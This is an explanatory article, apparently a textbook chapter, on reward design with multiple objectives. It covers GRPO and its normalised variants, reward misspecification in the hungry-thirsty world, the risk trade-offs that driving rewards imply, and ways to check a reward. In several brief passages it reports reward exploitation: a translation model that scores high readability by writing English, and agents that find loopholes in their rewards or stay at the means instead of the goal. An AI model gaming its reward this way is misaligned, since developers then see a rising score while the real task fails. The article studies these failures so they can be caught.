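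The learned rate matches nobody's own rate in the group. At a risk of 4 per cent, the bunny runs although half the group wants it to wait, and at 6 per cent it waits although the other half wants it to run. Recruiting more cautious people would also raise the learned rate, so whoever chooses the participants influences the trade-off. Giving each person their own η lets the model give more weight to people who answer carefully, but it doesn't help when those people want different things. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that even methods designed for diverse preferences can lose that diversity if they end by reducing several acceptable answers to one.

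One remedy is to learn several rewards. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses answers from an anonymous crowd to find a set of directions in which people's preferences differ. It aims to adapt the agent to individual users without assuming they all share one objective.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a separate reward model for each person, or teacher, so designers can ask an engineer about wear on a robot and an ordinary operator about whether it picked up the right object. In four simulated tasks, agents trained this way came closer to agents that knew the true rewards than agents trained with competing methods did.

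In LEMUR, each teacher judges pairs of behaviours under several slightly different weightings of the goals. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also attaches a set of weights to every comparison, because the better behaviour can change with the weights. A simulated teacher can easily answer as if safety had a weight of 0.6 rather than 0.5, but a person who could do so reliably would need little help stating the trade-off between the goals.

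Adikari and colleagues train a set of policies that weight the teachers differently, and each user picks the one they like best, so the weights aren't learned from feedback. This works if every user has their own robot. If two people share a robot and one cares more about safety while the other cares more about food, they still have to agree on which policy it should follow.

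## Several rewards in the training of language models

Goals also conflict in language models, where the developer usually chooses one policy for millions of users. Answers should be helpful, harmless, correct and brief, but adding useful detail makes an answer longer, and details that help a chemistry student could also help a poisoner.

A language model can already write when reinforcement learning begins. The state is the user's request, the action is the whole answer, and the reward comes once, after the answer, so there is no need for discounting. Some reward terms come from short programs that check a final number or count words, and others come from models that grade the answer.

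### A weighted sum with a penalty for drifting

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the usual objective as

J(π) = w₁E[r₁] + … + w_d E[r_d] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The last term penalizes drifting from π_ref. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the model's answers have become. If every answer it now gives is twice as probable as before, the penalty is β × ln 2, or 0.69β.

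The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(total reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.1 of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. So β also sets a trade-off, between reward and change from the starting probabilities. Multiplying every weight by ten made no difference to the bunny's best policy, but here it changes the best policy unless the developer also multiplies β by ten.

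### Equal weights, unequal influence

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program adds up each answer's weighted rewards. It then calculates the answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (the answer's total − the group's average total) / (standard deviation of the group's totals)

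Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5. Their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. That gives 0.20 for the first reward and 0.98 for the second, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. Modules with incomparable scales had the same problem, but here the standard deviations also depend on which answers the model writes, and they change as it learns.

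Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Training with GRPO raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the trained model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and got a readability score of 0.99.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a weight. Suppose all four answers to a hard question are wrong, two of them are brief, and brevity has a weight of 0.01. The totals are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as with a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents with an extra reward for prediction. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range had no consistent effect on the advantages, and training collapsed at every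 setting.

### GDPO on four answers

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward before adding them up, as Ichihara and colleagues had done a few months earlier. A training step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each question in a batch.
2. For each reward separately, the program subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation.
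3. It multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up.
4. It normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't lead to larger updates.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths question, and the reward gives equal weight to correctness and brevity. This example omits the fourth step because it doesn't change the order of the answers.

| Answer | Correct | Brief | GRPO: advantage from the total | Correct, normalised | Brief, normalised | GDPO: sum |
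|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1.00 | −1.73 | **−0.73** |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −0.42 |

GRPO gives B, C and D the same advantage, although B is correct. Liu and colleagues regard such ties as lost information. But this tie results from the developer's choice to give one point for correctness and one for brevity, and giving correctness a weight of 2 would break it. Their example with two answers is more convincing. If one answer earns no reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it twice the advantage for earning both.

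GDPO does separate B from C and D, but it puts the correct answer last. Three of the four answers are brief, so the long one stands out, and normalising exaggerates the difference. If a share p of the group earns a reward of 0 or 1, the normalised gap between earning it and missing it is

1/√(p(1 − p))

The gap in normalized score between answers that earn a reward and answers that don't is 2 when half of them earn it and 4.1 when 15 out of 16 do. If eight answers in a group of 16 are correct and only one is too long, length therefore counts about twice as much as correctness, even though the developer gave the two rewards equal weights.

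The experimental results also conflict. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools. Averaged over five runs, the model was 32.8 per cent accurate and used the correct format 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. They also trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on maths with a limit of 4,000 tokens, or word pieces, per answer. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, the model got 29.4 per cent right with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and it broke the limit less often with GDPO. Before this training, the model got 29.8 per cent right but exceeded the limit in 91.5 per cent of its answers.

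Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, got much worse results from GDPO when they trained two Qwen3 base models on maths.

| | Accuracy, 4B model | Within length limit | Accuracy, 8B model | Within length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Rewards added first | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| GDPO | **13.4%** | 97.8% | **14.7%** | 100.0% |
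| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

The GDPO models learned to give short answers but became worse at maths than before training. The exaggerated penalty for rare long answers might explain this, but nobody has tested that. The starting models may matter too, since Liu and colleagues used models already trained to reason or follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a log of practical training runs, lists four more failures with variants of GDPO, though one of those runs crashed or was unstable and another ran out of memory.

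Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, multiplies each normalised reward by its weight and standard deviation. This cancels the division in GDPO's second step, so B, C and D tie again. Within a group, DVAO puts the answers in the same order as the plain weighted sum and changes only the size of the update, which is smaller when the rewards disagree. So its advantage over the plain sum can't come from a better exchange rate between the rewards.

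### Brevity only for correct answers

Liu and colleagues also tried to make correctness matter more by lowering the weight on length. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The model clearly exceeded it more often only at a weight of 0.25. Length was the easier goal, and in the runs with the smaller model, both methods had nearly perfect length scores after about 100 steps.

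Changing the reward worked better. They gave the point for brevity only to correct answers, which set a different trade-off between brevity and correctness. In the example, C and D would lose that point, and the GDPO sums would be 2.73 for A, 0.42 for B and −1.58 each for C and D, which puts both correct answers ahead. On AIME, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Lowering the weight on length now steadily produced longer answers.

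OpenAI built a similar dependence into the safety training of GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer's helpfulness h and safety s from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

r = h × s

A very helpful but seriously unsafe answer gets 0, where an equally weighted average would give it 0.5. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, which scores higher than a fully helpful answer with s = 0.5. Safety doesn't have absolute priority, since an answer with h = 1 and s = 0.9 still scores higher than a completely safe one with h = 0.8.

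In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the new training made answers safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety on other requests stayed about the same. The new training also used different example answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from multiplying the scores.

### When accuracy falls and other scores rise

Performance on some goals gets worse during training even as the total reward goes up. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, compared nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own. They trained three small models on maths with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another score improved. Of these, 18 were on the two Qwen2.5 models and one was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base,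 so the model mattered more than the way of combining rewards.

The instability of training explains only part of the drop. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base finished with 53.5 per cent accuracy when accuracy was its only reward, but 35.9 per cent with an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. In other tasks, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and their pass rate on tests fell from 56.5 to 42.4 per cent. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the articles, but their score for covering the content fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

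Lu and Jiang derive a rule for when this should happen. For a small training step of size η,

change in a goal's average reward ≈ η × covariance(that reward, the total reward)

Performance on a goal improves if answers that do well on it also tend to have high totals. In the example with four answers, the correct ones have an average total of 1.5 and the wrong ones 1, so training on the sum should raise accuracy. If brevity had a weight of 2, the totals would be 3, 1, 2 and 2, so correct and wrong answers would both average 2 and accuracy would stay the same. With any higher weight, accuracy would at first fall, even though the best answer is both correct and brief.

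The rule applies to only one small step, and it did not account for some of the declines. For example, accuracy on the maths task fell from about 50 to 36 per cent even though the covariance was almost never negative on the training questions.

### Weights that change during training

Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on maths was 43.5 per cent instead of 35.8, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. By then accuracy had 74 per cent of the total weight, up from a third. COVER therefore protected accuracy by changing the trade-off, and it didn't stop the summaries from collapsing.

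Other methods reduce the weight of goals that the model has nearly mastered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each normalised reward by

w × (1 − s)^γ

where s is how close the reward's average is to its maximum, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the exponent γ (no longer a discount factor) controls the strength of the effect. If the four answers were the whole batch, s would be 0.5 for correctness and 0.75 for brevity. With γ = 1, the factors are 0.5 and 0.25, and B scores 0.07 against −0.36 for C and D, so the correct answer comes out ahead. In maths experiments, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

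*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. On a tool-use task, this raised a small model's accuracy from 32.6 to 33.5 per cent with GRPO, and from 33.8 to 34.0 per cent with GDPO. It added less than 3 per cent to the training time, whereas a method that compares gradients (the directions in which each goal would change the model) added 159 to 189 per cent. Correctness levelled off first, so the rule moved weight from correctness to format. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports a task where brevity was easy to learn; its weight settled near 0.2, and accuracy gained most of the difference. The two papers' rules moved the weight on correctness in opposite directions because they respond to how learning is going, regardless of which goal matters more.

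A developer can limit how far such a correction goes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train directly on pairs of better and worse answers for each goal, without reward models. When the goals' gradients conflict, their method adjusts the combined update to help the goal that benefits least from it. They found that this could favour a goal the user cared little about, so they cap each goal's share of the correction at the weight the user chose for that goal.

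### Admitting objectives one at a time

In *STAGE*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 15 goals, including accuracy, creativity and ethical compliance. They ranked the goals by difficulty in a short trial run and started training with the hardest. They added another goal whenever scores on the current ones had stayed close to their best, or after a maximum number of steps. They kept earlier goals in the reward and gave the most weight to each answer's lowest scores.

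| | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| All 15 goals from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| Goals added one at a time | 44.8 | 62.9 |
| Goals added one at a time, without the two over-refusal tests | 40.3 | 60.6 |
| All 15 from the start, without those two tests | 40.7 | 59.4 |

The scores are averages over 16 tests, graded by a language model. Most of the improvement comes from two tests that measure whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Without them, the smaller model does slightly better when trained on all the goals from the start. Tong and colleagues report only one run per setting. Keeping the earlier goals may matter more than the timing, since training on one goal at a time and dropping the previous ones lowered the smaller model's average to 6.6.

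### A small set of models

These methods help a developer reach a trade-off, and some change it in the process, but they don't determine how much accuracy a shorter answer is worth. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may be surprised by a model trained with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. They suggest training a few models with different weights and letting people compare the results.

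Their algorithm, PALM, relies on the fact that one model can be nearly optimal for many weights. Suppose one model, trained only for helpfulness, scores 0.9 for it and 0.5 for brevity, and another, trained only for brevity, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If 0.9 is the best possible score for each goal and we ignore the penalty for drifting, no model can score above 0.9 with equal weights. The second model scores 0.75, or 83 per cent of that limit, so a developer who accepts a loss of up to 20 per cent doesn't need to train a third model for equal weights.

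PALM lays out a grid of weights, trains a model only where it can't use such reasoning to rule out a larger loss, and then removes the models it doesn't need. With four goals, a grid of 14,911 settings required only 11 or 12 training runs and left five models. With two goals, PALM avoided only 20 per cent of the runs on average. Evenly spaced weights can also add a model to the set that differs little from another. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights gave nearly the same answer as one with all the weight on a single goal, but a model with weights of 0.70 and 0.30 gave a clearly different answer.

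The set covers only trade-offs that a weighted sum can reach, so it may leave out compromises like the foraging bunny's. The developer also has to decide who may choose from it. Users can reasonably choose how brief their answers are, but if they also choose the weight on harmlessness, other people may bear the consequences.

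## Checking whether the reward says what its author meant

Experts in reinforcement learning often write rewards that fail to describe the task, even when the task is tiny and they know what counts as success. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to train agents in the hungry-thirsty world, where an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty and success is measured by the number of steps it spends without hunger. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each wrote a reward made up of four numbers, one for every combination of hunger and thirst, and chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had to train at least three agents, and the designers of the ten best would get a ten-dollar bonus.

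A reward that counted the steps without hunger would have worked, and every algorithm available to the participants could learn from it. All but one of them still added something, such as a reward for not being thirsty. Of the 30 participants, 16 (53 per cent) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout its best policy kept the agent fed for fewer steps than the best policy for the plain count. The rewards failed more often when food and water were farther apart, with 25 leading to the right behaviour when the two were in adjacent corners but only 14 when they were in opposite corners.

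### Drinking for ever

One participant submitted these numbers:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. This ranking sounds sensible because a thirsty agent can't eat. But Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

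The reason becomes clear if we compare a trip to the food with staying put. Assume that an agent that drinks at every step never gets thirsty. It stays hungry and collects 0.3 per step. It collects the same 0.3 while walking to the food, so the walk there costs nothing unless thirst returns on the way. At the food, it eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten meals on average. Nine of these leave it neither hungry nor thirsty, which earns 0.7 more than drinking. The tenth leaves it thirsty, which earns 0.65 less. The meals therefore gain 9 × 0.7 − 0.65 = 5.65. Then the agent has to walk back hungry and thirsty, and each step of that walk earns 1.3 less than drinking. If food and water are k moves apart, the trip gains

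5.65 − 1.3k

At nine moves, the longest distance on the 4×4 grid, the agent loses 6.05 by going to the food, even if it doesn't get thirsty on the way. It has only a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of getting there without becoming thirsty, and otherwise it has to turn back without eating. At three moves, the shortest distance, a trip without thirst gains 1.75. The average gain, including trips cut short by thirst, is about 0.2, so the agent should go, and a designer who tested only that layout would see it eat.

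Lowering the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't repair the reward for distant corners, because the agent would still avoid walking that far while thirsty. If the other three numbers stayed the same, that value would have to fall below about −0.32 to repair it. The plain count doesn't have this problem because it doesn't penalize the walk.

Most of the experts (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and turned the ranking into numbers. Only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of these experts pointed out that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would stay at the water and collect it instead of looking for food. That expert's final reward still gave 0.5 for this condition, and it failed when the corners were far apart.

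Drinking is a means to eating, but these rewards treat it as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. In its example, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a valuable goal and starts again. If the wait lasts 50 steps on average and the goal is worth 20, a full cycle averages 52 steps and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. If the designer instead gives the intermediate state a reward of 1, as encouragement, the cycle appears to earn 0.40 per step, but the agent can earn 1 per step by staying in the intermediate state. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst possible outcome.

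Marklund and colleagues expect the danger wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely but can stay at the means indefinitely. Rewards learned from people can have the same fault. Someone who prefers a clip that ends at the water may be thinking of the meal to come, but the learning program treats the preference as a judgment of the clip alone and assigns reward to the water itself.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

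A reward can also describe the task correctly but work with only one learning method. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards for the hungry-thirsty world, leaving out some that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, counted the steps without hunger during training, and ranked the rewards by that count. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that the experts had written.

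They used Kendall's correlation to compare two rankings. It is roughly the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Rewards | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
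| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Learning algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on about 53 or 54 pairs in a hundred, when chance alone would give 50. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Its agents averaged between 43 and 51 steps without hunger in each 200-step run with γ = 0.8, but between 2 and 10 with γ = 0.99.

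Noise probably explains some of the low correlations, because ten agents per reward is a small sample and the ranking of rewards that all fail means little. But when Booth and colleagues retrained agents on the most extreme cases a thousand times, the differences remained.

They looked for the same problem, which they call overfitting, among the experts. They focused on the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layout, and used three standard algorithms to test every reward those experts had tried. In 15 cases (68 per cent), another of the expert's rewards clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. They counted a difference of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 runs as clear. That is an average of only 4 steps per 200-step run, so the 68 per cent may make the problem look more serious than it is.

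Some differences were much larger. With one of the algorithms, agents trained on a reward that one expert tried averaged about 28 steps without hunger per run, while agents trained on the reward the expert later submitted averaged 0.2. The submitted reward's values were up to 150 times as large. Dividing them by 100 gives values much like the earlier reward's, so the algorithm may simply have had trouble with their size.

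### People with no training in AI

Non-experts can write rewards too. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, had 15 people from an online panel watch videos of simple robots that moved a suitcase, stacked blocks or drove a passenger. They then described what each robot should do both as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by giving points to combinations of a fact and an action.

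About 47 per cent of the rewards but only 18 per cent of the goals produced the behaviour in the video. People often listed facts that were true for only part of the video, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. Five more people saw videos that showed when such facts stopped being true, and they got 73 per cent of goals and 67 per cent of rewards right. In a third version, where people gave points to facts alone, both figures were 67 per cent. Participants still found rewards harder to write. In the first version, a reward took them 1.8 times as long as a goal, and they rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals.

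In the first version, 53 per cent of the non-experts' rewards failed, the same share as in the experts' study, but the tasks aren't comparable. The non-experts' tasks involved no chance, and the robots couldn't get stuck in loops, so nobody could have made the mistake that keeps an agent at the water. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for reasons like these.

### The checks in order

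Designers can catch many of these errors, and several of the checks don't require a trained agent.

| Check | What the designer needs | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole specification | The written rules | Goals left out or counted twice, unclear endings |
| Calculate the exchange rates | Arithmetic and an outside standard | Too much or too little risk |
| Rank sample runs | Someone's judgement | Worse runs with higher returns |
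| Solve small cases exactly | A small version of the world | A best policy that nobody had imagined |
| Change the layout, discount factor and algorithm | Several solutions or training runs | A reward that works in only one setting |
| Log each goal separately | A trained agent | A good total that hides a bad trade-off |

A reward can be hard to check from the paper alone. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers on self-driving cars, and only one fully stated the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. They had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. Without them, nobody can work out how much reward a car loses by crashing.

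Reading the reward can also reveal a missing goal or two terms that cover the same outcome. If the reward has no term for comfort, nothing in it encourages the car to brake gently. A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both penalize a dented door, although the first also covers harms such as injuries, and the second covers repairs for things such as ordinary wear.

### Crashes per kilometre

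The next step is to calculate how much risk the reward makes worth taking and compare it with a figure from outside the project. Knox and colleagues did this for nine of the ten driving rewards. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, which requires no probabilities. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen if, say, a car earns 1 for each stretch of road and loses 1 for crashing. Driving four stretches and then crashing returns 3, while staying parked returns 0.

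For the other two rewards, they found the risk at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. If p is the chance of a safe trip, then

G(parked) = p × G(safe trip) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the earlier driving example, with returns of 0, 10 and −50, p is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. Counting the half trip before the crash, that is 5.5 trips, so if each trip is 10 kilometres long, the reward makes one collision every 55 kilometres acceptable. Knox also lists a published reward for crossing junctions, which gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Ignoring the small per-step penalty, ten successful crossings offset one collision.

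Knox and colleagues compared the nine rewards with an estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. They took the collision rate per kilometre for that age group, which is the highest of any, and multiplied it by 37 to account for drinking. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the estimate for drunk teenagers. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither fact comes close to explaining so large a difference.

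A designer might set a low crash penalty on purpose, because a car that has just started learning crashes all the time, and with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. The designer still has to know the proper value in both cases.

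The calculation should use the numbers that the learning algorithm receives. Some algorithms clip rewards, which means they limit them to a fixed range. If a designer sets −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving, and the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty becomes −1 and one safe trip makes up for one crash.

### Ranking sample runs

Most tasks have no accident statistics, but people can often say which of two runs is better. The designer can then check whether the better run also has the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues turned this comparison into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, where a trajectory is the record of one run. A person compares pairs of runs, a program compares the same pairs by return, and the score is

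σ = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the program put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's view. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the driving example, the reward is higher for a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a crash than for staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. Adding a certain safe trip and a certain crash gives four options, which form six pairs. The reward and people's preferences agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

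Without the gamble, the score would have been a perfect 1, even though an agent maximising the reward would take far too much risk. Similarly, ranking a meal above a quiet step and a quiet step above a death is consistent with every exchange rate from one to a thousand meals per death. The sample therefore has to include gambles, or long lives with both meals and deaths. Muslimani and colleagues also recommend using runs that differ visibly in behaviour, which they got from partly trained agents with different rewards. In the hungry-thirsty world, 12 such runs gave nearly the same result as 1,200.

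The score stays the same if the designer multiplies all the rewards by a positive number or, for runs that start in the same way, adds a potential-based hint. But it weights every pair of runs equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, and a reward that reverses only one of them scores 0.97, even if that means ranking a bunny that died above one that lived.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between two rewards for the hungry-thirsty world after seeing how an expert ranked 12 runs. Practitioners who saw only the rewards chose the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 93 per cent of the time with the coefficient, and 95 per cent with both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The ranking came from a count of steps without hunger, not a human expert, and the same count determined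 which choices were right. The experiment shows that practitioners can make good use of a reliable ranking, but a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

### Tuning eight weights

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The practitioners tried to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All of them could see the returns their weights gave the clips, and six could also see the coefficient.

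Agents trained on rewards from the six people with the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on rewards from the five without it. The six also reported 30 per cent less workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the other group. The groups were very small, and the 20 per cent figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one of the five rewards worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly at all.

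Since tuning took so much effort, the researchers also had a program choose the weights. It maximises the average over all pairs of

tanh(α × [return of the preferred run − return of the other run])

This is close to 1 when the preferred run has a much higher return, and close to −1 when it has a much lower one. As α grows, the average approaches the original coefficient. The curve is flat at both ends, so a comparison that the current weights get badly wrong has little influence on them. With the Bradley-Terry model, the usual way of fitting preferences, such comparisons keep their influence on the weights.

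The difference affected lap times in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the program learned from pairs of runs labelled by lap time. The new method gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0 and produced cars that averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with a weight of 0.5 and 278 seconds for the usual method. The new method could also produce different levels of caution. From examples of timid driving, it learned a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.5 in the game's standard reward, and the cars hit others less often but finished further back. In Lunar Lander, the new method succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the usual method 50 per cent, but the gap could have been due to chance.

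Ignoring comparisons that don't fit helps when people make careless mistakes, but it could be harmful if only a few comparisons involve a death and the program treats those as the mistakes. A designer who tunes weights this way also needs new comparisons for the check, because weights chosen to match the old ones will score well on them.

### Solving small cases exactly

Ranking tests only the behaviour that someone included in the sample. Few designers would think to include an agent that drinks for 200 steps unless they had already seen it happen. An exact solution finds such behaviour even if nobody has imagined it.

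The 4×4 hungry-thirsty world has 16 squares and four combinations of hunger and thirst, or 64 states for each layout. For a world of this size, a program can calculate the best policy by *value iteration*. It sets the value of every state to 0 and then repeatedly updates them all:

V(s) ← the highest average of r + γV(s′) that any action offers

When the values stop changing, the best action in each state is the one with the highest average. The agent doesn't have to explore or learn, so a bad policy is due to the reward or the discount factor. To judge the experts' rewards this way, Booth and colleagues found the best policy for each reward in the different layouts, ran it 100 times, and compared its number of steps without hunger with that of the best policy for the plain count.

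Large worlds are impossible to solve exactly, but a designer can often build and solve a small one with the same conflict, such as a corridor with a burrow, a meal and a wolf. Knox and colleagues suggest another method for when a trained agent does something odd. The designer takes a record of the behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the odd part, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole; if the corrected version does, the agent has failed to learn behaviour that earns more reward.

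### Changing the layout, the discount factor and the algorithm

Of the experts' rewards, 25 would have passed a test that used only adjacent corners, but only 14 worked with opposite corners. It makes sense to test the extremes first, such as the most distant food, the nearest wolf and the longest run.

A designer can vary the discount factor to check whether it helps set the trade-off, as it did when the bunny chose between the carrot top and the whole carrot. If the best policy changes at a value close to the one in use, the designer should decide which behaviour is right before training.

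Testing a reward with a second learning algorithm helps to detect whether it is overfitted to the first. Booth and colleagues, like Knox, would keep the reward that defines the task separate from the one that helps an algorithm learn, so that the designer can replace the learning reward when the algorithm changes. If a single reward does both, comparisons between algorithms are unfair, because the reward suits the algorithm the designer used to tune it. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their driving rewards had used trial and error.

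Knox and colleagues suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. A longer run gives the agent more time to find a loophole, so at least one test should last as long as the final training.

### Logging each goal separately

If a meal is worth 1 and a death −20, a bunny that eats 60 meals and dies once has the same total as one that eats 40 meals and never dies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend recording the total for each reward term separately. They trained simulated robots on a weighted sum of two terms, one for the task and one for the number of safety constraints satisfied. Raising the weight on safety soon made the robots take the constraints into account, but raising it too far quickly made them worse at the task. By plotting both totals against the weight, a designer can see how much task performance the robots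 lose for each gain in safety.

Averages can hide rare disasters even when the designer measures each reward term separately. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst few per cent of runs and at each group of users or situations on its own.

The log should include what the agent did as well as its points. *What Broke & Why* advises language-model developers to save the complete record of every run, with the reward for each component and a flag for any behaviour they want to watch. An agent that exploits a flaw in the reward scores higher, which looks like progress if only the score is logged. Full records also let developers go back to old runs when they think of a new question.

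### What no check covers

All of these checks compare the reward with another standard, such as accident statistics, a person's ranking or a task metric, but they can't show whether that standard is right. Booth and colleagues used a simple standard, the number of steps without hunger. For self-driving cars, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward serves the interests of everyone it affects. If the people affected disagree, a reward may score 1 against one person's ranking and much less against another's.

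The checks also work less well for qualities that nobody has put into numbers. In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight terms were enough to describe a good landing. If those terms weren't enough, a low coefficient would have shown that something was wrong, but no choice of weights would have fixed it. Sometimes people notice a missing quality only by watching, as the raters did when simulated humanoids got high scores while flailing.

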